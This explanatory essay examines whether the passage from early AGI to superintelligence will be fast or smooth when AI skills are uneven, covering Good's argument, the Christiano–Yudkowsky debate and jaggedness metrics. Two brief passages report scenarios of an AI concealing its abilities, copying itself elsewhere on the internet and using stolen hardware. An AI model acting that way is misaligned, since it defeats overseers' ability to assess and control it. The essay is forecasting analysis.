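# From early AGI to superintelligence: whether the passage can be fast or smooth when AI capabilities are uneven

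## The passage from early AGI to superintelligence, and why it is doubted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, about as well as a skilled person. Older AI systems each did one task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Definitions of AGI vary, and one well-known version requires an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Early AGI* means the first AI systems that roughly match skilled humans across most cognitive work, possibly with marked weaknesses. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field.

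The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called *takeoff*. The entry on takeoff at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines it as starting at a threshold, often put at "human level", and ending with a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, centres on a framework that measures takeoff economically, from AI that can automate 20% of jobs to AI that can automate all of them, where "can automate" means only that the AI is clever enough in principle. This period ends at about the point where LessWrong's begins, so two people who disagree about the length of takeoff may be measuring different periods. The doubt about uneven AI concerns the later period, beyond human level. It concerns both how long that period lasts and how sudden the change is, which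 are separate because a takeoff can be short without being sudden.

### Good's argument

The classic reason to expect a takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
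2. The design of machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make.

The argument skips a step between the third line and the fourth, which a reader can fill in. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so the machine, being a better designer than any person, should be able to improve on its own design. The improved machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) makes this repetition explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at intellectual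 work, including building AI. Each system must be better at building AI in particular, because a successor that was better only at poetry or chemistry would add nothing to the next round.

Good did not estimate how long each round would take or how much it would gain. If the gains shrink from round to round, or the rounds grow longer, the process could slow down and stop. Ord allows that in some cases this would happen quickly. Good also compared his machine with individual people, whereas large teams build modern AI. That difference may not matter much, because a company with one capable AI system can run many copies of it.

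For uneven AI, Good's definition is a more serious limit on the argument. His machine far surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity, so it has no weak skills and is already a superintelligence when the argument begins. Applying the argument to early AGI requires the further claim that a system which only roughly matches skilled people, and falls short of them in places, can do enough of the design work to start the process. That claim may well be true, but it does not follow from Good's four lines.

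In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good says that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people are more imaginative. He seems to have thought the main difficulty would come before the intelligence explosion, in building the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought this would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he devoted most of the paper, as its table of contents shows, to how brains might store memory and meaning.

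### How AI can speed up its own development

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Much of it is a cycle of small trials. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code to test it, trains a small model on computer chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. Changes that work in these trials go into the next large model. AI can help with any of these steps, and when it saves time, the next model can arrive sooner.

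AI has been used to improve AI for some years. Among Ord's examples, researchers in 2016 used AI to find better optimisation algorithms, which adjust a neural network's internal numbers during training. In 2022 others used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, so making it more efficient lets the same chips do more training. By 2026 developers were using AI to help write the code for new AI systems and to run experiments that improve such systems step by step.

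AI R&D differs from other uses of AI because its product is also one of its inputs. An AI that finds a better training method, unlike one that designs better bridges, improves the next model, which may then find a better method still. In this *feedback loop*, better AI speeds up AI R&D, which yields better AI. Many writers, including Ord, call this recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term very broadly, from the case where people still do almost all the work to the case where AI does all of it. In that sense the loop is already running, though weakly, so it does not have to start when AGI arrives.

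If the loop makes AI capabilities advance very quickly, Ord warns, then research on AI safety, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond will probably fall behind. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability than it would under slower progress, and competition could become winner-take-all. Smoothness also matters, because with larger jumps from one model to the next, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before much stronger ones appear.

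### The doubt

L Rudolf L (2024) argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI that replaces human labour would make factories, data centres and the money to buy them more important relative to people, and would weaken society's incentives to care about people. He was arguing against the common remark that money will stop mattering once AGI exists. His argument assumes that owners, prices and competition will still exist after AGI, at least for a while, which some LessWrong readers doubted.

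One commenter wrote that AI progress might be smooth and gradual, but that at some point a superintelligent process would start, and it would almost certainly belong to a single agent. A rival superintelligence would have very little time to emerge, because it would have to do so before the first could act on matter on the other side of the planet. Even if several appeared at once, the commenter expected them to reach a bargain over their goals and act as one. On this view, there would be no later economy in which capital could matter.

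Another commenter doubted that the transition would be that fast and smooth. They wrote that AIs at the time had very spiky capability profiles and that early AGI would probably be similar. A *spiky*, or "jagged", profile is one in which abilities vary widely relative to those of humans, so a system may be far better than people at one task and worse at another that looks easier. The commenter expected a period, perhaps short in clock time, in which several AGIs and humans would together influence what came next.

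The two disagreed less than this suggests. The forecaster replied that their view allowed for a smooth takeoff but did not predict one, and that they did not know what takeoff would look like, especially before AI does its own research. The doubter also expected fast progress, with superintelligence arriving within ten years unless civilisation collapsed first. In *A path to human autonomy*, an essay they linked in the thread, the doubter estimated that coding assistants were then speeding up AI research by about 5 to 20%, and thought that a speedup of more than 100% could set off explosive progress. They considered it plausible that, if AI became effective at AI R&D, algorithms would improve a millionfold in the time a thousandfold improvement had previously taken. They presented this as a bad case that had a reasonable chance of happening and that society should prepare for.

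The doubt is that uneven skills make the passage slower or less smooth than it would be if skills were even. A takeoff of a year or two could still be consistent with this. That makes the claim harder to refute than a flat prediction of slow progress. It is also harder to confirm, because nobody will get to observe an evenly skilled AGI for comparison.

### The four premises

The doubter went from spiky profiles to a slower passage in two sentences, without giving the steps between. Spikiness alone implies nothing about speed. To get to the conclusion one needs something like this:

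1. Present AI systems are spiky.
2. Early AGI will be spiky.
3. AI R&D needs the skills in which AI is weak as well as those in which it is strong.
4. The strong skills cannot quickly repair the weak ones.

*Conclusion:* the passage from early AGI to superintelligence will be slower, or less smooth, than it would be if AI's skills were even.

The observation about present systems is only evidence for the prediction about early AGI. It is also the part of the argument that goes out of date fastest, because it described the models of its time and developers have released several generations since. If the unevenness comes from how developers now train their models, a change of method could remove it before AGI arrives. The prediction would then be wrong even though the observation was correct.

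The prediction also depends on how AGI is defined. If a system with any serious weakness doesn't count as AGI, uneven progress delays the start of the takeoff, which may then be short. Under a looser definition, AGI arrives earlier and the passage to superintelligence is longer, even if the same systems are built at the same times.

An AI system's weaknesses slow AI R&D only if the research needs the skills it is weak in. A system that could not fold a shirt or judge whether a joke is funny might still be an excellent AI researcher. But if a system wrote superb code and could not tell which experiments were worth running, people would have to supply that judgement, and each turn of the feedback loop would have to wait for them. The judgement would be a *bottleneck*, an input or task whose slow growth limits the whole process.

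People who disagree about this premise often disagree about how AI has advanced so far. Some think progress has come mostly from researchers trying many variations, measuring the results and scaling up whatever works. Large numbers of fast AI engineers could do that, and lacking deep scientific imagination would hardly hold them back. Others think progress has also depended on a few conceptual advances and on good taste in choosing problems. An AI system without those abilities might refine current methods very quickly while people kept looking for the next ones. Both views have some support in the history of the field, which is one reason to measure directly how well AI does each part of the research.

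Even a real bottleneck has little effect if AI can remove it in a week. A system that is strong at programming but weak at planning long projects might write thousands of practice projects, build an automatic test for success and train its successor on the results. This should work best where success is quick and easy to check. It looks harder where results take months to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new line of work and learns only much later whether the choice was good. Similarly, one reason LessWrong gives for a gradual takeoff is that an AI may have to learn from feedback in the real world, which arrives in real time however fast the AI runs. Another is that the learning algorithm may require too much of the available hardware, in which case a system could identify exactly what it lacked and still have to wait for the chips.

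The argument therefore depends mostly on its last two premises, which bear on speed more directly than on smoothness. If a weak skill holds back the research but improves at a steady rate, the passage will be slow but smooth. An argument for a rough passage needs the further premise that weak skills improve irregularly, so that progress stalls at one of them and picks up again once that skill has improved enough.

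Spikiness can also be a reason to expect a fast or abrupt passage. The feedback loop may only require AI to excel at AI R&D, in which case it could start while AI is still poor at much else. And if a single weak skill is holding back a system that is otherwise superhuman, fixing that weakness may cause a sudden jump in what the system can do overall.

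## Fast, smooth and sudden takeoff

A *fast* takeoff takes little calendar time. Whatever its speed, a takeoff is *smooth* if capability makes no large jumps above the earlier trend, and *sudden* if it does. A *hard* takeoff is both fast and sudden. The size of a jump can be measured by how long the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. A new model that is ten years ahead of the trend is clearly a large jump, while one that is two months ahead is not.

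In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length alone. On his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers use "fast" more loosely, and many would call an eighteen-month takeoff fast, though it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

### Four combinations

The best-known picture is the hard takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, sketched an example in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). A company first uses an AI system tentatively to help build smaller systems. It then has the next version work on its own design, and the resulting system is much better at building AI. The excited staff give that system ten times as much computing time. It produces a more deeply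 general system, which conceals its abilities, copies itself elsewhere on the internet and reaches superintelligence on stolen hardware. Yudkowsky offered this as one of many possible courses.

A takeoff can be both fast and smooth, though people often overlook this possibility because "smooth" sounds leisurely. One commenter on LessWrong gave an example based on the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Suppose that training an AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴. The second figure is about 3.3 times the first, so a developer whose training runs grow threefold each year would get from the first to the second in little more than a year. The takeoff would still be smooth, because models of intermediate size would have intermediate abilities and no model would depart from the trend.

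In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that takeoff would be something close to slow and smooth. He expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over many decades, with no single moment at which industrialisation happened.

The slow but sudden takeoff gets the least attention, though an example is easy to construct. Early AGI could arrive and then stall for fifteen years because nobody can get it to learn from projects that last for months. A new training method solves this, and within weeks AI is far better than the best human engineers. It then stalls for another ten years on experimental science, until a second discovery removes that weakness. The passage takes about twenty-five years, but nearly all the progress happens in two short periods.

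A takeoff can also change from gradual to sudden. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario in which progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, and a hard takeoff begins once it crosses some threshold. Observers of the gradual phase would have good evidence that progress was smooth, but would be wrong to expect it to stay smooth.

### Christiano's test

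Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy instead of AI capability. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and he calls this "slow takeoff". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), put the current doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test is therefore whether growth spends some time at an intermediate rate before it becomes extreme.

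The test requires the acceleration to last a minimum time as well as to be gradual. Suppose that output grows by 3%, 10%, 25% and 60% in successive years and then by 100%. The first four years multiply output by about 2.3, so this world passes. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years, then by 40% and then by 100%, it rises by only about half before the one-year doubling, and the world fails because its acceleration is too short. AI capability could rise along an unbroken curve in both worlds. The result also depends on how quickly businesses and governments adopt new technology. A sudden leap in capability that took ten years to spread through the economy could pass.

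Christiano's "slow" takeoff would have larger effects, sooner, than a fast one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he explained that the disagreement is mostly about the period before powerful AGI exists. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then, while his opponents imagined a world much like that of 2018 in which someone was about to gain a decisive advantage. If superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios, AI has a greater effect at every earlier moment in Christiano's. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with two superimposed curves, where the "slow" one is higher throughout.

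Yudkowsky thought this comparison unfair because people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect superintelligence to become possible later. Measured from 2021, a gradual takeoff might have its large effects later than a sudden one.

The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may bring superintelligence sooner than a sudden one, because AI helps to develop its successors from an early stage rather than only near the end. That seems right if building superintelligence is equally hard in both cases. But a sudden takeoff might happen because there is a simple design that nobody has yet found, and finding it early could bring superintelligence sooner than gradual acceleration would.

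The same post objected that, seven years after Christiano's proposal, people were still using "slow" for something that might be faster than "fast", and that policymakers would take it to mean there was plenty of time. It recommended "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Some commenters thought "smooth" would mislead too, since it suggests progress steady enough for ordinary people to follow. Another pointed out that a "slow" takeoff means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, so any pair of opposites carries too little information. People could instead say "a months-long takeoff" or "a years-long takeoff", and specify the start and the end.

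This kind of confusion had already led one writer to catalogue definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, after repeatedly asking people to be specific and finding that they meant something other than expected. The word "slow" has also made Christiano's view sound more conventional than it is. His continuous takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts, as *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes.

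### The 2021 debate

Christiano's case in its short form has two parts: it is easier to build a cruder version of something, and a cruder AGI would have almost as large an impact. With its supporting assumptions filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, it is possible to build a slightly worse one.
2. Many well-funded groups will be trying, so one of them will build the slightly worse one first.
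3. The slightly worse one would have almost as large an effect on the world.
4. People will put it to use well before the better one exists.

*Conclusion:* the world, including its economic output, will already be changing very quickly when extremely powerful AI arrives.

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but thinks it implies very little, because "before" might mean an hour before. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was built in Chicago in 1942. An hour earlier, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, but nobody had time to make use of it in that state. Christiano's best reply applies the premise to the dangerous ability itself. If some system can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do so in a month, and the earlier one would have started the takeoff. This reply is strong if self-improvement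 comes in degrees, but that is one of the things they disagree about.

The second premise depends on competition. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players, improved much faster than earlier Go programs had. Christiano attributed this to the change from lone programmers to a large laboratory. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time of takeoff, and large, cheap gains are rare in a field that has received so much money. Yudkowsky replied that a crowded field can still have neglected areas. A small group might invest in an odd design that its rivals had ignored, or discover a trick that the design needs to work at all. Christiano agreed that this happens constantly in individual projects but thought it rarely puts one far ahead of the best existing systems.

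The third premise drew the most argument. Yudkowsky objected that a system can contain nearly all the ideas of a later one and have almost none of its effect. He could not think of a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. His main example was chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to human brains but who have not built a tenth of a civilisation.

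Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve these undeveloped abilities. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they should find such improvements early and one at a time. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally hires salespeople, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

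Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows how a modest change in the design of a mind can open up a very wide range of abilities, whatever the designer was aiming at. Evolution selected people for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also design nuclear reactors. Alexander came away convinced that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight. It shows that such a change is possible, but not how likely AI developers are to come across one before they have built many useful systems without it.

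Yudkowsky objected to the fourth premise mostly because of government regulation. He pointed out that designing a vaccine can take a day while getting permission to sell it takes far longer, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would change very little. Rules on housing, medicine and transport would likewise prevent most useful AI from adding much to output. World output could then stay on trend until a system was powerful enough to act without permission. Alexander adds, in support of Yudkowsky's view, that an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities, so growth would look normal until it acted.

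Christiano replied that restrictions are weaker in much of the economy, including factories, solar panels, semiconductors and everything that goes into a data centre. He doubted that every country would refuse to build. Adoption needn't be very wide either, because a handful of technology companies could grow from a small share of the American economy to 10 or 20% of it. But he conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and one day became willing. His argument therefore requires people to use the intermediate systems as well as build them.

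Economic output is a poor guide in another case. One commenter on the post about terminology expected software improvements to drive a short, smooth takeoff, but did not expect very high economic growth before AI was far beyond human level. The commenter agreed with Christiano about the shape of AI progress and with Yudkowsky about economic output.

### When AI overtakes the people who build it

The feedback loop was the other main point of dispute. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission in a nuclear reactor sets off. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 reduces a reaction to about one part in 22,000 of its original strength, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times stronger. A very small improvement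 can therefore completely change how a process with this kind of feedback behaves.

Christiano's answer focused on the point when AI overtakes people in contributing to AI progress. People already improve AI at some measurable rate, and AI's contribution starts far below theirs but grows faster. AI should overtake them when it is improving itself about as fast as they were already improving it. He estimated that the impact of AI would then double in about a year, rather than in weeks. He asked why AI should overtake people only when it can double its own capability in ten seconds. Progress would speed up noticeably at the crossover but could become extremely fast only later.

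Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could draw the graph. He asked what its vertical axis would be, and when exactly human intelligence had been "as fast as" evolution. Christiano suggested tracking the computation needed for a fixed task, or the quality of results achieved with fixed resources. Yudkowsky agreed that these would be good to measure but didn't see why they should predict when AI becomes dangerous.

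Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its income each year. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. This made his view hard to test in advance, as Christiano complained, although Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence for it.

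Their disagreement was also one of degree, since Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Alexander. His doubling test is still undecided because world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one. The result would count against his view if superintelligence arrived while the economy was still growing at its usual rate.

### Smoothness depends on what is measured

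The dispute is partly about which quantity has to be smooth. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any assumption about IQ. Suppose that an AI system carries out tasks one step at a time, that its chance of getting a step right rises by two percentage points a year, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. The figures below are invented for illustration.

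| Year | Success on one step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 39% | 0.008% |
| 2 | 93% | 48% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Scores on single steps or short tasks improve steadily, while scores on the long task barely change for three years, rise slightly in the fourth and then jump. If the system reaches 99.9% per step in the sixth year, its success on the long task rises to about 90%. Even the long-task column looks regular on a logarithmic scale, since it grows about eightfold each year. An observer in year 3 with the right graph could have predicted the jump, although the system would still have been useless that year to anyone who wanted to employ it.

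Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which makes the leap less sharp, and people can have the same effect. If a researcher checks the work every ten steps and repairs any errors, the project depends on success over ten steps, and the help it gets from AI grows steadily. If nobody checks, the 100-step column applies, and the same improvement in AI can speed up research abruptly.

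### What each side assumes about uneven skills

Christiano thinks competition keeps AI's useful skills fairly balanced. If a system is excellent at most parts of a job and one cheap improvement would make it ten times as useful, some company will make that improvement, so the weakness should not last long. For the same reason, he rejects the idea that early AI is like a person with a handicap that shrinks until it disappears, at which point everything changes. If general reasoning is very useful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some of it early.

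Overall progress can be smooth even when skills advance very unevenly, if AI has many uses and different weaknesses disappear at different times. The argument doesn't cover weaknesses that are valuable but very hard to fix. Competition gives companies a reason to work on these, but it doesn't ensure that they will succeed soon or by small steps.

Yudkowsky sees a much deeper kind of unevenness. In 2021 he described systems such as GPT-3 as general in a broad but shallow way. He thought they had learned a huge number of patterns wherever there was enough data, but were less general than a chimpanzee in some important respects. On this view, AI may become superhuman at many tasks while still lacking the core ability that lets people master unfamiliar ones.

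When an AI system acquires that core, it will already have strengths that early humans lacked. Our ancestors couldn't write code, do exact arithmetic or access their own design when they began to think abstractly. An AI might be able to do all three as soon as it becomes general. This is one form of the argument that adding a missing final component would cause a jump.

The two pictures differ on whether AI's weaknesses are separate or have a common cause. If poor planning, poor judgement and poor learning from experience are separate problems, developers can work on them one by one, and progress should be fairly smooth even if some take a long time. If a single missing general ability causes all three, they may persist through years of progress elsewhere and then disappear together.

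## What a spiky capability profile is, and whether it lasts

A capability profile is spiky, or jagged, when it is uneven relative to human ability. A spiky model would beat nearly everyone on one test and lose to nearly everyone on another. Scores of 90% on one test and 40% on another do not by themselves make a model spiky, because people may also find the second test harder.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner points to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, but struggled to see whether the lines in a simple picture crossed once or twice. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* calls such patterns "nonintuitive", since a person who can answer the questions can almost always count the crossings.

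Some researchers use "jagged" for a more local kind of unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) deals with models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. Changing the phrasing or formatting can be enough to change whether the answer is correct. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several senses of the word, including a behavioural one in which small differences in a model's values lead to very different conduct. The argument about takeoff mainly concerns unevenness between skills, but local errors also matter because they determine how long people can leave a model to work alone.

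### The jagged frontier experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gave the field the phrase "jagged frontier". The frontier is the limit of what AI can do well. It is jagged because AI may do well at only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a professional. The paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available.

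Every consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, a project with 18 parts that included proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The other half worked on a brand strategy problem that required reconciling figures in a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes.

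| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average quality (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand problem: rated coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

AI made the consultants better and about 25% faster on the shoe project. On the brand problem, it made their answers more coherent but more often wrong. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the decisive point in the interviews, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. The introduction to prompting seems to have made this worse.

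The experiment is good evidence that the frontier was jagged, but it does not show how jagged. The researchers tested tasks in advance until they had some that GPT-4 did well and one that it did badly, so their selection partly created the contrast. They also measured people using AI, and some of the loss on the brand problem came from misplaced trust, since a consultant who ignored GPT-4 would have done as well as the control group.

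### Measuring the spread

Measuring jaggedness requires a list of skills and a human standard for each. Morris, Altman and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose three kinds of list in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026).

A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, needs only ten or twenty entries and rests on established psychology. But nobody has shown that a model that scores high on "memory" will do well in a job that needs memory, and a list based on human minds may omit abilities that only machines have. A list of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is easier to interpret and fits existing tests. But it can become very long. One European catalogue contains about 14,000 skills. A list of the tasks people use AI for suits policymakers, but it always lags behind events, because people have to adopt a system before anyone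 can count what they do with it.

For each skill on the list, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a human group:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people differ. If human scores follow a bell curve, a z of +2 puts the model ahead of roughly 98% of the group, and a z of −1 puts it ahead of about 16%. Morris and colleagues limit z to a range such as −3 to +3, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not outweigh all the others. Their *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across the list.

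J measures only the spread. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse at everything. The average z-score measures the overall level.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests, the 2025 AIME (a competition for strong mathematics students) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | J |
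|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better overall and less jagged, mostly because its score on the puzzles rose from 41% to 75%. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the arithmetic rather than a finding about Gemini, which would require far more than two tests.

The example also shows how easily the index can mislead. The AIME has 15 questions and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 correct, so it had almost no room to improve. A perfect score gives a z of only +2.50. Perfect scores on both tests would give a J of about 0.47, however much the model's real abilities differed. A model can therefore appear to become smoother because it has reached the top of the easier test. The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics scores compare Gemini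 with students who qualified for the competition, while the puzzle scores compare it with a broader group. Comparing it with ordinary adults on both tests would have made the mathematical spike larger.

### People are uneven too

Jaggedness is defined by comparison with people, so one could object that it reflects human abilities more than AI's. Morris and colleagues partly agree. They call the concept "inherently anthropocentric" and use groups of people as the standard because, they note, no single person is equally good at everything. But a group is also better at some tasks than others, and a model with exactly the same strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. People are extremely jagged by a computer's standards, because they can recognise a friend's face in an instant but cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads.

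The objection is correct about the concept but does little to weaken the argument about takeoff. AI companies organise their work around what skilled people can do. If an AI system cannot do part of a job, someone else has to do that part, even if the system would look well balanced by some other standard. The human profile matters less if the company can reorganise the work to suit the AI, for example by running a thousand cheap experiments where a good researcher would have chosen ten.

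People with uneven skills can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A company can pair a brilliant programmer who writes badly with an editor who cannot program. But copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so running more of them adds speed without filling any gaps. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* suggests combining different models to smooth out the unevenness in scientific work, but this works only if the models have different weaknesses. If all developers train their models in much the same way, the models may all be bad at the same things.

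### Training on answers that a computer can check

Whether early AGI will be spiky depends on why current models are spiky. One cause is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic score is used to reinforce whatever led to success. Toner points out that this works very well on tasks with a good score to aim for. A computer can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a program to see whether it works, so models have improved very quickly at mathematics and coding.

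Her counterexamples are no harder intellectually, but their results are harder to check. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear. Arranging summer camps for several children means weighing dates, reviews and where their friends are going, and it is unclear how to score the result. This helps explain why AI performance corresponds so poorly to human ideas of difficulty. People judge difficulty by the effort a task takes them, but training depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result.

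Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards specific goals, but they do not test this. Which answers are checkable can also change. If a developer found a reliable way to score business plans automatically, this cause of jaggedness would stop applying to business plans.

### Uneven data

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which covers some subjects much better than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala (2024) on facts that rarely appear in the training text. They argue that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must invent answers about such facts at or above some minimum rate. Training can make this worse if it rewards confident guesses over admissions of ignorance.

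Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, while language models learn from a thousand to ten thousand times as many. A shortage of written material on a subject is therefore a much greater handicap for a model than for a person.

Some knowledge is hardly written down. Toner gives the example of her husband, a chemist, whose work involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and building others. In Germany he could consult a scientist with perhaps forty or fifty years of laboratory experience. The scientist could in theory have given the same advice over a video call, so giving it would count as a "cognitive" task under a common definition. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system giving equally good advice without similar hands-on experience.

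Part of this pattern has an older explanation. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with basic perception. If he was right, weaknesses in vision and movement may persist even with better data, until developers have enough computation to overcome them.

### Missing context and memory

A model may also fail because it lacks information that a human worker would have. Toner contrasts a computer program, which is text a user can give to the model, with a colleague's job managing research grants. The colleague has to use several awkward university websites and know which official instructions are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers an email or a phone call. Little of this is written down in one place, and a system built to handle it at one university might be useless at another.

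Even when a model has the information, it may not retain it. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consulting experiment, argues that a major source of jaggedness is that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. A new employee can learn from a mistake and still remember it a year later, whereas a model usually starts each job with the abilities it had at the end of training, plus whatever notes someone gives it.

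A result from July 2026 shows how much the notes can matter. OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems, but the model scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. When OpenAI changed the harness so that the model retained its earlier reasoning and could compress a long history, its score tripled. With the new harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

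Part of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore a lack of short-term memory, which developers could fix without training a new model. The test does not show that they can fix long-term learning as easily. Keeping a record of one game is much simpler than turning a year of varied work into lasting skill.

### Uneven allocation of training

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes a more general explanation. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that reduces its error. Each adjustment improves some skills more than others, and Shu and Wei call a skill's share of the immediate effect its share of "optimization energy". They claim that a limited training budget goes mainly to the skills that reduce the error fastest and leaves the others underdeveloped.

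The theory makes three main assumptions:

1. Each skill changes smoothly as the model's internal numbers change.
2. No adjustment makes any of the skills under study worse.
3. A skill's gain from an adjustment is roughly proportional to the skill's share of it. The gain lies between α and β times that share, multiplied by the size of the adjustment.

Their main theorem is that if some skills accumulate much more of the training than others, their gains must be uneven too. The variance of the gains made during training is at least α² times the variance of the accumulated training, minus a correction that is small when each adjustment is small. Unlike the index that Morris and colleagues use, this measure is defined without reference to people.

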